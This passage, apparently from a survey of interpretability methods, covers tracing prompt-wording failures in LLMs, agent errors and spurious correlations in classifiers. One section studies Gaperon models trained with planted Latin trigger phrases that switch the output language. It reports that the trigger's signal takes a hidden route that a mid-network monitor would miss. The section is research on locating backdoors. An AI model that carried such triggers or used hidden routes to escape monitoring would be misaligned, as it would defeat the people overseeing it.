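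For each input in a pair, the lens gives a list of token probabilities at every layer. Han and colleagues define the first divergence layer as the earliest layer where the two inputs' top tokens differ. On average, it was about two layers earlier in flipped pairs than in the others, at layer 9.1 versus 11.6 in Mistral, 13.0 versus 14.7 in Llama-3, and 17.2 versus 19.5 in Qwen.

Their Cascading Amplification Index describes what happens after that layer. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence Δ, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

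index = (number of steps at which Δ rises) / (number of steps from the first divergence layer to the last layer)

Here are three invented pairs in a model with eight layers, where the top tokens first differ at layer 3.

| Pair | Δ at layers 3 to 8 | Rising steps | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.05, 0.04, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
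| C | 0.02, 0.60, 0.58, 0.56, 0.54, 0.52 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |

Pairs A and B have the same index, even though A ends with very different predictions and B with nearly identical ones. Pair C also ends with very different predictions, but its index is low. The index does not account for how much the difference grows at each step, so it is not an amplification factor, despite its name.

This may be one reason it predicts flips only weakly. In Mistral, the average index was 0.616 for flipped pairs and 0.545 for stable ones, and the gaps in the other two models were smaller. The AUC was 0.679 for Mistral, 0.593 for Llama-3 and 0.560 for Qwen. For Qwen, the first divergence layer did slightly better, at 0.605. The risk scores of Hu and colleagues, which also used the model's original margin, exceeded 0.9 on other models and questions.

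A difference can also grow through most of a model without changing its decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compared prompts using names associated with Black people to prompts using names associated with White people. The size of the average internal difference rose from near 0 to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last, and the model treated the two groups alike.

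The logit lens is also limited to information that the output matrix can already turn into the right tokens. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, computed a direction from worked examples of a task and added it to the activations of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this steered the model to correct answers even though the lens rarely showed the answer at any layer. The additions worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. A first divergence at layer 13 therefore doesn't mean that the failure began there.

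### Three proposed types of failure

To look for causes, Han and colleagues ran two interventions on the first 60 flips from each model. They replaced the activations at the changed token positions with those from the original run, one layer at a time. Separately, they set the output of one attention or MLP block to zero and checked whether the answer became correct.

| Model | Recovered by patching | Recovered by removing an MLP block | Proposed type | Best repair |
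|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 | Localized | 27 of 222 (12.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 | Distributed | 16 of 305 (5.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 | Entangled | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

They call a model's failures localized if patching recovers more than half of them. If patching recovers fewer than 10%, the failures are distributed when removing attention blocks helps more often than removing MLP blocks, and entangled when the reverse is true. Their scheme doesn't classify models with recovery rates between 10% and 50%. In their interpretation, the change passes through a narrow bottleneck in Llama-3 but spreads through redundant pathways in the other two models.

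The repairs were meant to test this classification. Steering, which adds the average difference between original and reworded runs to the activations, worked best for Llama-3 and Mistral. Retraining only layers 3 to 5 of Llama-3 recovered 11.3% of its failures. In Qwen, steering and retraining each recovered 7.2%, while directly editing MLP weights slightly increased the number of failures and mostly produced malformed text. Han and colleagues interpret the higher rate for Llama-3 as support for their classification, but about seven in eight of that model's failures remained.

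### Do the types hold up?

Patching recovered none of 60 failures in Qwen, which is hard to explain by the model's internal structure alone. If two prompts line up token by token, restoring every changed token before the first layer recreates the original prompt and so the original answer. Restoring them just after the first layer should usually have nearly the same effect, because little of the change has reached other positions by then.

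One possible cause is misaligned tokens, as in the faulty pair described earlier, because "$5" and "5 dollars" can differ in length and order. Models also split names and numbers into tokens differently, so misalignment could affect one model more than another.

The ablation results don't fit the types well either. Removing a single MLP block corrected almost half of Qwen's failures, which is surprising if the damage is spread across many redundant pathways. Llama-3 had an average of 5.8 attention blocks and 5.0 MLP blocks per failure whose individual removal restored the correct answer. That looks more like a close decision that many disturbances can reverse than a narrow bottleneck. Setting a block to zero is a large disturbance, since later layers rarely receive such an input. Removing the same blocks on input pairs whose answer did not flip would show how often this changes an answer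 anyway.

The distinction between distributed and entangled failures depends on very few cases. Removing attention blocks recovered 27 failures in Mistral and 24 in Qwen, while removing MLP blocks recovered 21 and 29. Moving three failures from the larger count to the smaller would erase the difference in Mistral and reverse it in Qwen.

The repair rates add little support. Llama-3 would rank first among three models one time in three by chance, and the gap between its 12.2% and Qwen's 7.2% is small enough to arise by chance too. The study shows that these three models responded differently to one set of interventions, but it doesn't show that failures in language models come in three types.

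### What newer and larger models add

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged prompts by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, or by inserting irrelevant sentences. They tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. Patching the damaged positions had the largest effect in the early layers. In later layers the effect moved to undamaged positions, and finally to the last position. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern, so the zero for Qwen2.5-7B probably does not reflect how Qwen models in general process damaged prompts.

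Recovery also depends on which positions the analyst restores. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) trained short sequences of vectors that, when placed before the prompt, turned correct answers to logic problems into wrong ones. The table shows how much of the resulting shift in answer scores disappeared when Chen restored different positions at a late layer.

| Model | All prompt tokens | Answer position only | Logic problem only |
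|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74% | 1% | 0% |

Restoring the whole prompt recovers most of these failures, but an analyst who restored only the logic problem would conclude that patching doesn't work on them. Restoring the whole prompt is a coarse test that doesn't identify a route through the network.

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, patched only the last position. They asked Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models how much they agreed with political statements, then changed the statements' grammar or reversed their meaning. In both families, replacing the whole output of a middle or late layer restored the original answer most effectively. Since the answer is computed from the last position, replacing a late layer's output there comes close to replacing the answer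 itself. Huang and colleagues therefore say that their method finds places where restoration works, not where the shift began.

Newer models are still sensitive to wording, though larger ones tend to be less so. The highest flip rate for any type of rewording was 27.0% in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model and 19.0% in the 12-billion-parameter one. Part of this drop may come from caution, because the larger model gave clear opinions less often and the flip rate excludes unclear ones. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found lower sensitivity in larger models, using an internal measure on 50 open models, in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*.

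How easily a behaviour can be located may vary within a model family. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) had Qwen3 models continue rhyming verse and copied activations from the last word of the first line. The copying had almost no effect in the two smallest models, but its peak effect rose from 0.48 in the model with 4 billion parameters to 0.74 in the one with 32 billion. A type assigned to one Qwen model may therefore not fit a larger one.

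Other differences between model families do persist across sizes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) measured the share of layers that change noticeably when instructions precede the user's message. The share was at most 20% in six Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and between 36% and 64% in three models based on Llama. This measures how much a model changes internally rather than the route an error takes, but it shows that comparing families is worthwhile if each has several sizes.

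Predicting failure has generalized better than locating it. Garg and Beck trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on the first layer's output at the last prompt position. The probe predicted failures with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.80 in all five models and, unlike the amplification index, needs no undamaged prompt for comparison. However, these AUCs combine results from lightly and heavily damaged prompts, so the probe may partly detect how damaged a prompt is. Flagging the 10% of prompts the probe rated riskiest caught 16% to 33% of the failures.

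### Planted triggers as a known cause

With an ordinary failure, nobody knows the true cause in advance, so a wrong trace can go unnoticed. Gaperon, a family of French and English language models, allows a partial check. Its developers trained the models to switch from English to French or German after particular three-word Latin phrases, so researchers know which part of the input causes the switch. They still have to find the path the signal takes through the model.

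*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared real trigger phrases with false ones of the same length in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Patching showed that the trigger's signal formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. Of the ten attention heads that carried most of the signal, three to six were also among the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was simply in French or German, far more than chance would produce.

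Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over heads the model already uses to choose its output language. Italian and Spanish had no triggers but depended on many of the same heads, so planting the triggers is unlikely to have created those heads.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered information about the phrase into the last position, and no single head contributed more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passed through the middle layers to the last layer's MLP block, which turned it into a preference for French words and accounted for about 62% of the effect.

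Probes trained on ordinary sentences recognised French text at every layer, but they classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers. Yet corrupting the last position at any layer removed the switch to French. A monitor that looked for signs of French in the middle of the network would therefore miss this trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as being at right angles to the model's ordinary French direction, but they also report that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so the geometric claim is weak there. Their finding that everything passes through the last position follows partly from the design, because that position holds the end of the trigger phrase in the earliest layers and the model computes its prediction from it in the last layers. The middle layers are more informative, because the model could have rebuilt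 the signal from other positions there but did not.

The two studies disagree about what happens before the last layer. In the same model, Lasnier and colleagues found important heads for the French trigger in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found no component between layers 8 and 30 that reliably built up the signal, only an unstable contribution from attention in layer 17. Lasnier and colleagues used false phrases as the comparison and patched in average activations, while Kulumba and colleagues mainly replaced the phrase with noise.

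Removing the shared heads helps reconcile the results. It made German text harder to predict in all three models but had almost no effect on French in the two larger ones. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that extensive training on French gave the models redundant routes. The evidence that a trigger needs the ordinary language heads is therefore strongest for German, which Kulumba and colleagues left out because their results for it were inconsistent. The evidence for a hidden route comes only from French. In both accounts, the model's usual mechanism for producing French takes over by the end. However, the two teams share members, and neither tested another model family.

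The results are encouraging about the tools' ability to identify the cause, but less so about their ability to trace its route. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the phrase, the effect of all 128 heads they tested fell to nearly zero, as it should. But the early part of the trace depended on what replaced the phrase. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the replacement was noise, and 47% when it was common English words. From layer 7 onwards, the two versions agreed within about 3 percentage points.

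### An agent that invents buttons

Failures are harder to trace in agents because each action changes the next input. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a web agent that operates websites by clicking and typing. The model was given a list of the actions available on each live page, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it attempted were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not among its options.

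Adding noise to parts of the prompt and restoring activations suggested that the list of actions influenced the agent's choice. Restoration raised the probability of the word "Search" by up to 0.36 when the noise was in the list, and by less than 0.02 when it was in the task description. However, the list is long, and this test did not show which entries misled the agent. The source of a choice also varied, since in about half of the valid steps the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from its own history when noise hid the list.

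Good input pairs were also hard to build, because valid and invented actions came from different pages, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried removing the action the agent had correctly chosen. The agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs were no longer comparable after a single step.

No small set of components explained the errors. The best of many combined edits, which strengthened the attention heads in layer 22 and weakened the MLP blocks in layers 22 to 24, corrected 8.9% of the invented actions but broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Amplifying a single MLP block tenfold could make the agent fail, but the agent then wrote strings of meaningless characters instead of plausible buttons, which shows that an intervention can cause a failure without reproducing the one under study.

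As with damaged prompts, the failure was easier to predict than to locate. A probe on the last prompt token predicted an invented action with an AUC of 0.80 before the agent had written anything. Steering along a similar probe's direction, at the point where the agent starts to specify a page element, corrected 85% of the invented actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. If those rates held for the whole dataset, steering would reduce the share of invented actions from 32.6% to about 10%, while the best edit to components would reduce it to about 31%. An action on the list can still be the wrong one for the task.

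The direction also depended on how the prompt presented the choices. When Aghzal and colleagues changed the choices from a structured data format to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and steering became much less effective.

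## Telling a spurious correlation from a legitimate one

The researchers in the previous section started from failures, so they already knew that the output was wrong. A spurious correlation is harder to recognise, because a network that relies on one usually gives correct answers on data like its training data. Tracing can show that the score for "cow" depends on grass, but not whether it should. To judge that, an analyst needs information from outside the network, such as inputs that have the cue but not the label (or the reverse), statistics on how often the two occur together, or the judgement of a person who knows the task.

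### What counts as spurious

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which exists in the data, from a shortcut, which appears when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. The correlation can come from the world or from how someone collected the data. Waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, so even a fair sample of photographs would contain that link. If most of the waterbird photographs happened to carry a signature, a fairer sample would remove the link between signatures and waterbirds.

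In statistics, a "spurious" correlation usually means one that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and nighttime brightness, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the brightness, but the link is stable enough to be useful. Under the definition used here, such a cue is legitimate wherever the link holds.

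Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a cue harmful if it alone can make a classifier predict the class. For example, some ImageNet photographs of hummingbirds also show a bird feeder. Classifiers trained on ImageNet label both an empty feeder and bees on a feeder as a hummingbird, even though ImageNet has a class for bees. A feeder is visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and part of one in another 15%, so a cue can become harmful without appearing in most of a class's photographs.

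This criterion covers only some of the errors. The toy network labels an empty meadow "cow", so grass is harmful by this criterion. But the network also fails to recognise a cow on sand, and photographs that contain only the cue can't reveal that error.

### The test, step by step

An analyst first defines the cue precisely enough to check whether any given input contains it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model write each suspected textual cue as a short program that returns true or false.

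The analyst next traces the cue. In the toy network, most of the loss from removing the grass altogether comes through h1. But h1 also carries the evidence from the cow's shape, so the analyst can't remove it to reduce the influence of the grass without losing that evidence too.

The analyst then changes the cue in many inputs while keeping the core feature fixed, and compares accuracy across groups, each of which is one combination of label and cue. The lowest of these accuracies is called the worst-group accuracy. Here are invented results for a cow classifier on 1,000 photographs.

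| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy | Accuracy after changing the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, grass | 475 | 456 | 96% | 32% |
| Cow, no grass | 25 | 7 | 28% | 92% |
| No cow, grass | 25 | 10 | 40% | 88% |
| No cow, no grass | 475 | 456 | 96% | 44% |

Overall accuracy is 92.9%, but worst-group accuracy is 28%. That group has only 25 photographs, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 48%.

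A low worst-group accuracy does not prove that the classifier relies on grass, because cows on sand might stand farther from the camera. The last column rules out this explanation, since the classifier recognises 92% of the same cows when they are edited onto grass, and only 32% of the easy cows when the grass is removed. Editing can leave visible edges, so the analyst should also edit some photographs to move cows from one meadow to another and check that accuracy stays near 96%.

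Ravuru and Srivastava apply a similar test to MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times higher when the word "never" appears. To find out whether a model uses such a cue, they first check whether it predicts the label associated with the cue unusually often on examples that contain the cue but have a different label. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the cue, and another language model checks that the relation between the sentences has not changed. A cue passes if removing it significantly lowers the model's probability for the associated label.

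BERT relied on nine of the ten cues tested and RoBERTa on six, although both are language models trained on the same data. RoBERTa was unaffected by cues for contradiction that BERT used. In a sentiment task, the test found no cue that the model relied on, and trying to remove the model's supposed bias towards the correlated cues did not help.

These results show why correlation in the data is not enough, but the test has weaknesses. Changing "he never left" to "he stayed" removes the cue and keeps the meaning, but it also changes the verb. When several cues occurred in one example, the program normally removed them together, so some of the effect credited to one cue may belong to another. The judgement that a cue is irrelevant also comes from a language model, which is prompted to propose surface patterns that the task does not logically require.

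### Different recordings are not an edited cue

When inputs are difficult to edit, researchers compare natural examples with and without the cue. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained some classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always occurred with a second sound, such as applause with laughter, and others on recordings of the target without the second sound. The table shows recall averaged over two groups, the target class and all other classes combined.

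| Target and cue | Trained without cue, tested without | Trained without cue, tested with | Trained with cue, tested without | Trained with cue, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Dog, clock | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Bird, wind | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Car, male speech | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

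Bolaños and colleagues conclude that a classifier learned the shortcut if it was trained with the cue and did significantly worse without it. Four classifiers met this condition. The dog classifier did not, even though every dog in its training data appeared with a clock, so a perfect correlation does not guarantee that a classifier will learn the shortcut.

The comparison is less clear for birds. The sets with and without wind contain different recordings, and the classifier trained without wind also did 0.08 better on the windy set. About half of the 0.18 gap may therefore come from differences between the recordings rather than a shortcut. The evidence is much stronger for liquid sounds, where the classifier trained without the cue did equally well on both sets. Most of these figures have a margin of error of about 0.06 or 0.07.

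### Which layers a shortcut affects

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured which parts of an image classifier a shortcut damages. They used three known cues: a small digit blended into the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, the background behind the birds in Waterbirds (a set of composite photographs), and gender, which they linked to hair colour in CelebA (a set of celebrity portraits). They divided each of four architectures into six blocks and trained it on clean data, where the cue did not predict the label, and on skewed data, where it almost always did. In a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, the digit cue raised the error on clean test images from 4.3% to 25.3%.

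To divide this rise of 21 points among the blocks, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained mixed networks. In one design, they trained a complete network on clean images and, in parallel, a second set of later blocks on skewed versions of the same images. After every step, they copied the clean network's early blocks into the mixed network, so its later blocks could adapt to them gradually. A second design swapped the clean and skewed data. This gave two measures for the early blocks:

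encoding = error(all blocks skewed) − error(early blocks clean, later blocks skewed)

forgetting = error(early blocks skewed, later blocks clean) − error(all blocks clean)

Training on the skewed data raised the ResNet-18's error from 4.3% to 25.3%. Encoding is the part of this rise that disappears if the early blocks never train on the skewed data, and forgetting is the part that remains if only the early blocks train on it. For the first four blocks, encoding was 85% of the rise and forgetting was 5%. Keeping the skewed data from those blocks would therefore lower the error to about 7.5%, while training only those blocks on it would raise the error to only about 5.3%. The early blocks made the cue easy to use but lost very little information about the object.

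Adding one ResNet-18 block at a time gives each block's share of the total. Small negative values are within or close to the experiment's noise.

| Block | Digit: encoding | Digit: forgetting | Background: encoding | Background: forgetting | Gender: encoding | Gender: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 7% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 11% | 1% | 12% | 1% | −3% | 0% |
| 3 | 26% | 2% | 19% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
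| 4 | 46% | 2% | 27% | 3% | 23% | 3% |
| 5 | 16% | 19% | 35% | 29% | 65% | 16% |
| 6 | 0% | 76% | 0% | 67% | 6% | 80% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcuts are spread through the network, with shallow layers mostly encoding the cue and deep layers mostly forgetting core features. "Shallow" is relative, since the first block contributes little and encoding peaks in the fourth or fifth of six blocks. "Forgetting" can also mislead, because training the sixth block, which is only the linear layer that turns features into class scores, on clean data would remove 76% of the damage from the digit cue. Most of the information about the object was therefore still available, but the final layer used it poorly.

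No single block explained the shortcut. When the researchers varied one block at a time for the digit cue, the largest share for any block was 66% for encoding and 5% for forgetting. The encoding shares added up to 144% and the forgetting shares to 11%, so the effect of one block depends on how the others were trained.

The type of cue also affects where a network encodes it. Dataset and architecture together explained most of the variation in location (the paper gives both 84% and 87%). *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a similar difference in chest X-rays with artificial cues. Noise across the whole image made a ResNet-18 overconfident from the earliest layers, while localized cues did so mainly in later ones. The paper suggests that a network needs little processing to detect the noise.

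### Stage-by-stage results on audio

In *SpurAudio* (2026), Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem examined the same question in networks that learn a new class of sound from one or five examples. They mixed sounds such as coughing with backgrounds such as church bells, then tested the networks on clips whose backgrounds matched those in the examples or did not. The networks were most accurate when the backgrounds matched, less accurate on clips with no background, and least accurate when the backgrounds did not match.

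With five examples per class, the gap between matched and mismatched clips was already 5.4 to 8.2 percentage points after the first block of a ResNet-12, depending on which of four classifiers used that block's output. At the final layer, the gap was 10.5 to 11.2 points for three classifiers and 5.7 points for the fourth, which compares local parts of the recordings. With one example per class, the gap after the first block was at most 2.8 points.

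The first block seems to matter much more here than in the image experiment, but the two studies measured different things. Abu Ayoub and colleagues measured how much the background affects a classifier that uses a given block's output. Even an untrained first block would pass the background on. Tsoy and Konstantinov compared each block with the same block after clean training, so they measured only the changes caused by the correlation in the training data. The audio result therefore shows that the cue is available early, but not that the early layers learned the shortcut.

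A cue can be available throughout a network but affect its output through only a few components. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, linked actors' names to the ratings of film reviews and found specific attention heads that focused on the names. These heads pushed a language model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. A name's path through the network may be easier to isolate than an image background's because a name occupies only a few tokens.

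### Automatic discovery from concept circuits

The test above requires a suspected cue. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for cues automatically in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They train a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary model that reproduces the outputs of the MLP blocks using a small number of active features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and decoder vectors, which determine what it adds at each later layer. The connection from feature s to feature t has the strength

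w = (sum of the decoder vectors of s at the layers between s and t) · (encoder vector of t)

This number is the same for every image. Unrelated features can have a large w by accident, so Chen and colleagues multiply w by the share of inputs on which both features are active.

For each class, they choose the feature with the most influence on the class score. They then count how often other features are active with it in images of that class, using three datasets to reduce the bias from any one of them. A feature counts as spurious if it has a strong connection but is rarely active with the chosen feature, and as causal if it has a strong connection and is often active with it. A feature that is often active with the chosen feature but weakly connected counts as non-discriminative, meaning that many classes may share it.

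In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, this rule flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Both match earlier findings by Neuhaus and colleagues. The paper demonstrates the rule only on these two classes and does not score it against a full set of known cues, so its false-alarm and miss rates are unknown.

An invented example shows how both kinds of error could arise for "cow".

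| Feature | Connection | Share of cow images | Result of the rule | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow's shape | Strong | 95% | Causal | Yes |
| Grass | Strong | 90% | Causal | No |
| Ear tag | Strong | 10% | Spurious | Yes |
| Udder | Strong | 15% | Spurious | No |
| Sky | Weak | 80% | Non-discriminative | Yes |

The rule misses grass because most photographs of cows show grass, whichever dataset they come from. It wrongly flags the udder because a core feature can be hidden in most photographs. Accidental connections are another problem, because Chen and colleagues attribute a large w between features that are rarely active together to interference. Multiplying by co-activation reduces the interference but also lowers the scores of the rare cues that the rule is meant to find.

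Chen and colleagues ran a separate experiment on Waterbirds, a dataset where the true cue is known. They extracted one circuit from images with water backgrounds and another from images with land backgrounds, then replaced every feature that appeared in only one circuit with its average. Accuracy on waterbirds on land, the worst-performing group, rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Ablating random active features instead lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group to 22%.

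This is good evidence that the circuits contain background features, but it does not test the discovery rule, because the researchers had already sorted the images by background. They also report results for only two of the four groups. If the model had simply become more likely to answer "waterbird", its accuracy would fall on landbirds on water.

### The graffiti behind "freight car"

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) starts from a single image. Its residual replacement model represents the residual stream at each layer by sparse autoencoder features, plus an error term, and averages each feature over all patches. The importance of the connection from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is

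importance = (change in m per unit of d) × (change in d per unit of u) × (u − u′)

where m is the class's logit minus the average logit of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. This is attribution patching applied to one connection.

The search keeps the k most important features in the last layer, then works backwards. At each earlier layer, it keeps the k features with the strongest connections to those already chosen. The method also corrects gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. On 1,500 ImageNet images, its circuits for a standard vision transformer had an average faithfulness of 94% across circuit sizes, compared with 65% for a simpler method that neither corrected gradients nor selected features by their connections.

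With k = 3, the circuit for a photograph of a freight car showed features for graffiti, containers and wheels feeding into the final "freight car" feature. The researchers repeated this for seven ImageNet classes with known spurious cues, using one image per class. A person picked out the spurious feature in each circuit, and the researchers then ablated it.

| Class | Ablated feature |
|---|---|
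| Freight car | Graffiti |
| Hummingbird | Bird feeder |
| Koala | Eucalyptus |
| Fireboat | Water jet |
| Hard disc | Label |
| Gondola | Houses or river |
| Racket | Tennis court or player |

The paper measures the effect by the AUC for distinguishing images of the real class from images that contain only the cue. It compares the result with that of SpuFix, a repair by Neuhaus and colleagues that analyses all the training images of a class and removes the cue's positive contribution to the class score.

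| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| Spurious features ablated | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

Ablating features found in single images achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement. This suggests that a spurious feature found in one image often matters for other images in the class.

However, the researchers already knew which cues to look for, so the experiment does not show that a person would recognise an unknown one. The comparison also lacks a control that ablates other features from the same circuits. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the effect on the seven classes, which make up only 350 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A fall of 0.1 percentage points means about 50 more misclassified images. If all of them belonged to these classes, accuracy on those classes would have fallen by about 14 percentage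 points.

### False alarms

Several of the ablated cues are informative. A water jet is good evidence for a fireboat, and eucalyptus makes a koala more likely. People use such context too, and Neuhaus and colleagues do not treat it as harmful unless the cue alone triggers the prediction. Even then, the harm depends on where people use the classifier. If someone used it to count koalas in photographs of eucalyptus forests, most of which contain no koala, the cue could cause frequent errors. Those errors would be rare in a collection where eucalyptus seldom appears without a koala.

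A person can make this judgement fairly quickly if a program first narrows the candidates. Neuhaus and colleagues had a researcher inspect ten components of the network's activations for each ImageNet class. This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious, and a second person rejected 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes. This check could remove false alarms but not find cues the first person had missed. SHIFT, a repair method discussed later, also relies on a person to decide which features are irrelevant.

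### Misses

If every cow in the test data stands on grass, the group of cows without grass is empty, and worst-group accuracy can't reveal that a model relies on the grass. Statistical filters can make this worse. UNMASK has an optional filter that discards cues found in nearly all examples of a class, on the assumption that they define the class, so it would also discard a spurious cue that appears in every example.

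A cue can also act through many weak paths. Suppose 100 units in one layer each add 0.02 to a score. Together they add 2, but any three add only 0.06, so a circuit limited to three features per layer would miss most of the cue's effect. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports a possible case in chest X-rays, where the signs of a shortcut were spread over many regions of the image. The paper presents this interpretation tentatively, partly because the visible signs of the disease, pleural effusion, also vary in position.

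A method can find the right part of an input but describe it too vaguely. Bolaños and colleagues isolated the moments that most influenced their audio classifiers, had six audio-language models describe them, and kept the descriptions on which at least three agreed. These descriptions clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts. For birds and wind, the only description was "continuous sound", so someone would have to listen to the recordings to identify the cue.

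The training data can help with such cases. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use the cosine between the gradients of a training image and a test image to measure how similarly the two would change the network's weights. They then calculate which pixels of the training image most affect that similarity. For a hummingbird prediction, this could highlight the feeder in the training photographs, showing where the network learned the cue. In their experiments, the method revealed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary heatmaps of the test image did not show.

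## Checking that a traced route is real and stable

A circuit-finding program always returns a circuit, even when the network has no compact route for the behaviour in question. The graffiti circuit for "freight car" came from one photograph, and another photograph might have given a different circuit. Five checks help an analyst decide whether to trust a route:

1. Run the route alone, with everything else ablated. Does it still produce the network's output?
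2. Ablate the route and keep everything else. Does the behaviour disappear?
3. Run both tests on random routes of the same size. Does the traced route do better?
4. Trace again from new examples and reworded prompts. Does the same route come back?
5. Repeat the tests with a different ablation value. Do the results hold?

### Running the route alone

Marks and colleagues score the first check with a formula for faithfulness:

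faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the output metric for the full network, m(C) is its value when every unit outside the circuit is ablated, and m(∅) is its value when every unit is ablated. A circuit that matches the full network's value scores 1, and one that matches the fully ablated network's value scores 0.

If ablation sets activations to zero, m(∅) is 0 in the toy network, so the faithfulness of h1 at (1, 0.5) is 4.5/5.5 = 0.82.

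Researchers usually average the metric over many inputs, which can hide inputs on which the circuit fails. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such inputs by combining 1,000 prompts with 1,000 comparison prompts for each of three published circuits. They ran the circuit on the first prompt of each pair and filled in the rest of the model with activations from the second. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions, which is zero when the two are identical.

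| Circuit | Average | Exceeded by 1% of pairs | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming a function's next parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The indirect-object circuit did worst on an ordinary prompt in which Tiffany and Sean went to a house and Sean gave a basketball to someone. GPT-2 Small predicted "Tiffany", while the circuit predicted "them". The greater-than circuit did better, since its top prediction matched the model's even in the ten worst pairs.

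These pairs were a harsher test than the pairs used to find the original circuits, which kept details like the place and the object the same in both prompts. With matched pairs, the average for indirect objects fell to 0.59, but the worst pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. The researchers suspect that romantic objects bring in parts of the model outside the circuit. Their list of the ten worst pairs is weak evidence for this, because it contains only six different sentences, three of which mention a basketball.

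A simplified account of a network can also match it on familiar inputs but fail on new kinds. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets. They compressed the vectors that determine where one attention head attends, keeping as few as 4 of their 32 dimensions. The compressed model gave nearly the same answers as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original stayed almost perfect, but the compressed model often disagreed with it.

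In models trained on Java code, simplified heads likewise matched the original less well on other programming languages, though not on more deeply nested Java. Friedman and colleagues simplified single heads, not circuits, so their results show only that circuits could have the same problem. An analyst can test for it by measuring faithfulness on kinds of input that were not used to find the route.

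### Removing the route

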